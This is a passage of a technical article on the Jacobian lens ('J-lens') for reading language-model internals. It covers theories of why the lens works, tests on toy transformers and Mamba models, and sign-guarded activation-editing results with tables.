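The averaged Jacobian therefore responds most to steps whose effects are large and stay the same across later positions and across texts. In the earlier example with opposite 60-degree rotations, a and ρ_τ are both 1 but ρ_c is 0.5, so the lens gives such a direction half the weight of one that passes through unchanged.

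Lag coherence should be higher for topics than for grammar. A step that represents a document's topic will probably promote similar words at every later position, but a step that represents a part of speech may promote nouns at one position and verbs at the next, so its effects cancel. This may be why Claude's J-lens readout showed a concept the model had been told to keep in mind during another task.

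None of the three factors depends on how much hidden states vary along d. A direction can therefore remain after averaging even if it accounts for almost none of the hidden states' variance. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the token parts of concept vectors are small.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers that predict sequences generated by three hidden variables. Separate experiments targeted each of the three factors by giving the variables different persistence, different speeds of rotation, or different chances that the preceding token reverses their meaning. The strongest directions of the averaged Jacobian lined up with the variables in the predicted order, with one exception in one run. The results for context coherence were noisier. For a variable whose meaning flipped half the time, context coherence should have been zero,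 but it was much higher in the transformers. The transformers seem more likely to use directions that work the same way in every context, which would make a fixed lens more useful than the theory alone implies.

These are toy models, and the theory leaves out part of the real lens. It covers only effects on later positions (τ ≥ 1), while the J-lens also includes effects at the position where the step occurs. The skip path acts at that position, and its effect has perfect context coherence regardless of what the direction means.

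### An average of what comes next

Yan and colleagues proposed a different explanation of why the J-lens works in August 2026. They argue that it approximates the best linear prediction of the model's future outputs.

1. Let f(h) be the last hidden state averaged over the current and later positions, treated as a function of the hidden state h at layer l.
2. The linear map that best predicts f(h) from h, in the least-squares sense, has the matrix W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)^-1, plus a constant offset.
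3. By Stein's lemma, which also links templates to J-lens vectors, the average Jacobian of f equals W* if h is Gaussian.
4. So J_l h is the best linear prediction of the average last hidden state, apart from the offset, and W_U turns this prediction into words.

Ostrow and colleagues reject the third step because hidden states are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few enormous entries. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the gap and derive a formula for it. They attribute the lens's failure in early layers to this gap and to the nonlinearity of the later layers.

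This account is in tension with Nanda's. If the J-lens were just a regression, it should pick up correlations, as the tuned lens does, and skip to the answer. But the J-lens predicts an average over later positions, while the tuned lens predicts only the next token, which could explain some of the difference between them. The account also treats f as a function of h alone. This raises the same problem as for templates, because a regression can use correlations with other positions and the Jacobian can't. The two would then differ even for perfectly Gaussian hidden states.

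A few pairs of positions account for most of the Jacobians' squared size. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a close neighbour. Others involve a few positions that influence much of the later text or are influenced by much of the earlier text. Yan and colleagues conclude that the lens mostly shows the next few tokens and a small number of important concepts.

They then fitted lenses only to selected pairs. For prompts with known intermediate concepts, the table shows the average number of layer-position combinations at which the concept was in the lens's top ten.

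| Pairs of positions used | Places where the concept appeared |
| --- | --- |
| All | 18.7 |
| Largest 20% | 22.1 |
| Largest 10% | 22.0 |
| Largest 1% | 16.5 |
| Each position with itself only | 17.1 |
| All except each position with itself | 15.0 |

Using the largest 10–20% of pairs gave a modest improvement, though the measure counts a concept as found if the lens shows it anywhere, even where the hidden state doesn't contain it. In the fifth row, a lens fitted without any later positions found the concepts almost as often as the full one. This is a problem for Nanda's explanation, because it means effects on later words can't be the main reason the J-lens finds them in Qwen3-8B.

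The evidence for short horizons is weaker. If the J-lens mostly showed the next few tokens, its top token should match the next token well before the end of the network, but on average it matched only in about the last layer. A large Jacobian also doesn't guarantee a large share of the average, because in Ostrow and colleagues' formula, large effects cancel if they differ from text to text.

### Mamba and the recurrent state

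Both theories concern derivatives and averages, so they should apply to models without attention. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* tests the lens on Mamba models, which carry information between tokens in a recurrent state that each layer updates with each token. The paper fits one J-lens to the residual stream, as usual, and another to the recurrent state, using the derivative of the final hidden states with respect to the state's entries. The table gives the scores for finding intermediate concepts in a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters.

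| Prompts | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens on residual stream | J-lens on state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-hop facts | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Multilingual | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Order of operations | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Rhymes | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Associations | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Typos | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

On the residual stream, the J-lens beats the logit lens on only three of the six sets. In Nemotron 3.5, a larger model that combines Mamba layers with attention, it does so on one. So carrying output rows back through an averaged Jacobian doesn't always help, even for reading. In the middle of Mamba-2, one entry of the hidden states is typically 128 times as large as the median entry, and it gives many J-lens vectors a large shared component. But removing that component from the lens lowered three of the six scores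 by 0.03–0.04, so the outlier doesn't explain the poor results.

The state did better on every set. One prompt asked about the northern neighbour of the US state where the Space Needle stands. At one layer, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, the word dropped out of the top 100 at every layer during "its northern border", then returned at the last position. A concept missing from the residual stream at one position may still be available to the model. In transformers, attention can likewise retrieve a concept from earlier positions.

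The interventions were less successful. The usual coordinate swap adds (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s), so if the hidden state already contains more of the target than of the source, the swap moves it *away* from the target. The paper proposes a sign-guarded version that always moves towards it:

h' = h + |v_s · h| (v_t − v_s)

with both vectors scaled to length 1. In the first test, the model had to name a member of a category, such as a country, and the edit succeeded if the target word entered the top five. In the second, the ordinary swap changed the intermediate concept of a two-hop question, and the model had to give the answer that fits the new concept. For Pythia the edits changed the residual stream, and for the other models they changed the state as well.

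| Model | Naming, swap | Naming, sign-guarded | Two-hop, swap | Two-hop questions answered correctly without edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-2.8B | 61% | 75% | 6% | 21% |
| Mamba-1 | 19% | 96% | 7% | 22% |
| Mamba-2 | 34% | 99% | 8% | 28% |
| Mamba-3 | 28% | 93% | 7% | 30% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 21% | 100% | 17% | 54% |

The sign-guarded edits were not matched to the swaps in size, so larger steps may explain some of the edits' advantage in naming. The two-hop scores are low partly because the models were weak and could answer only a fifth to a half of the questions to begin with. Still, Pythia is the model on which the J-lens beat both other lenses at reading on all six sets, yet swaps along the same vectors almost never produced the right new answer.

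Sign-guarded edits on two-hop questions often failed. After an edit from Einstein to Newton, a model asked for the scientist's first name should answer "Isaac", but a typical failure was to answer "Newton", because the edit had made the word more likely without supplying the concept. In Mamba-3, sign-guarded edits to the state alone produced the correct new answer in 16 of 90 cases. When the same edits also changed the residual stream, they produced it in none, perhaps because directly promoting the word made it more likely than the answer.
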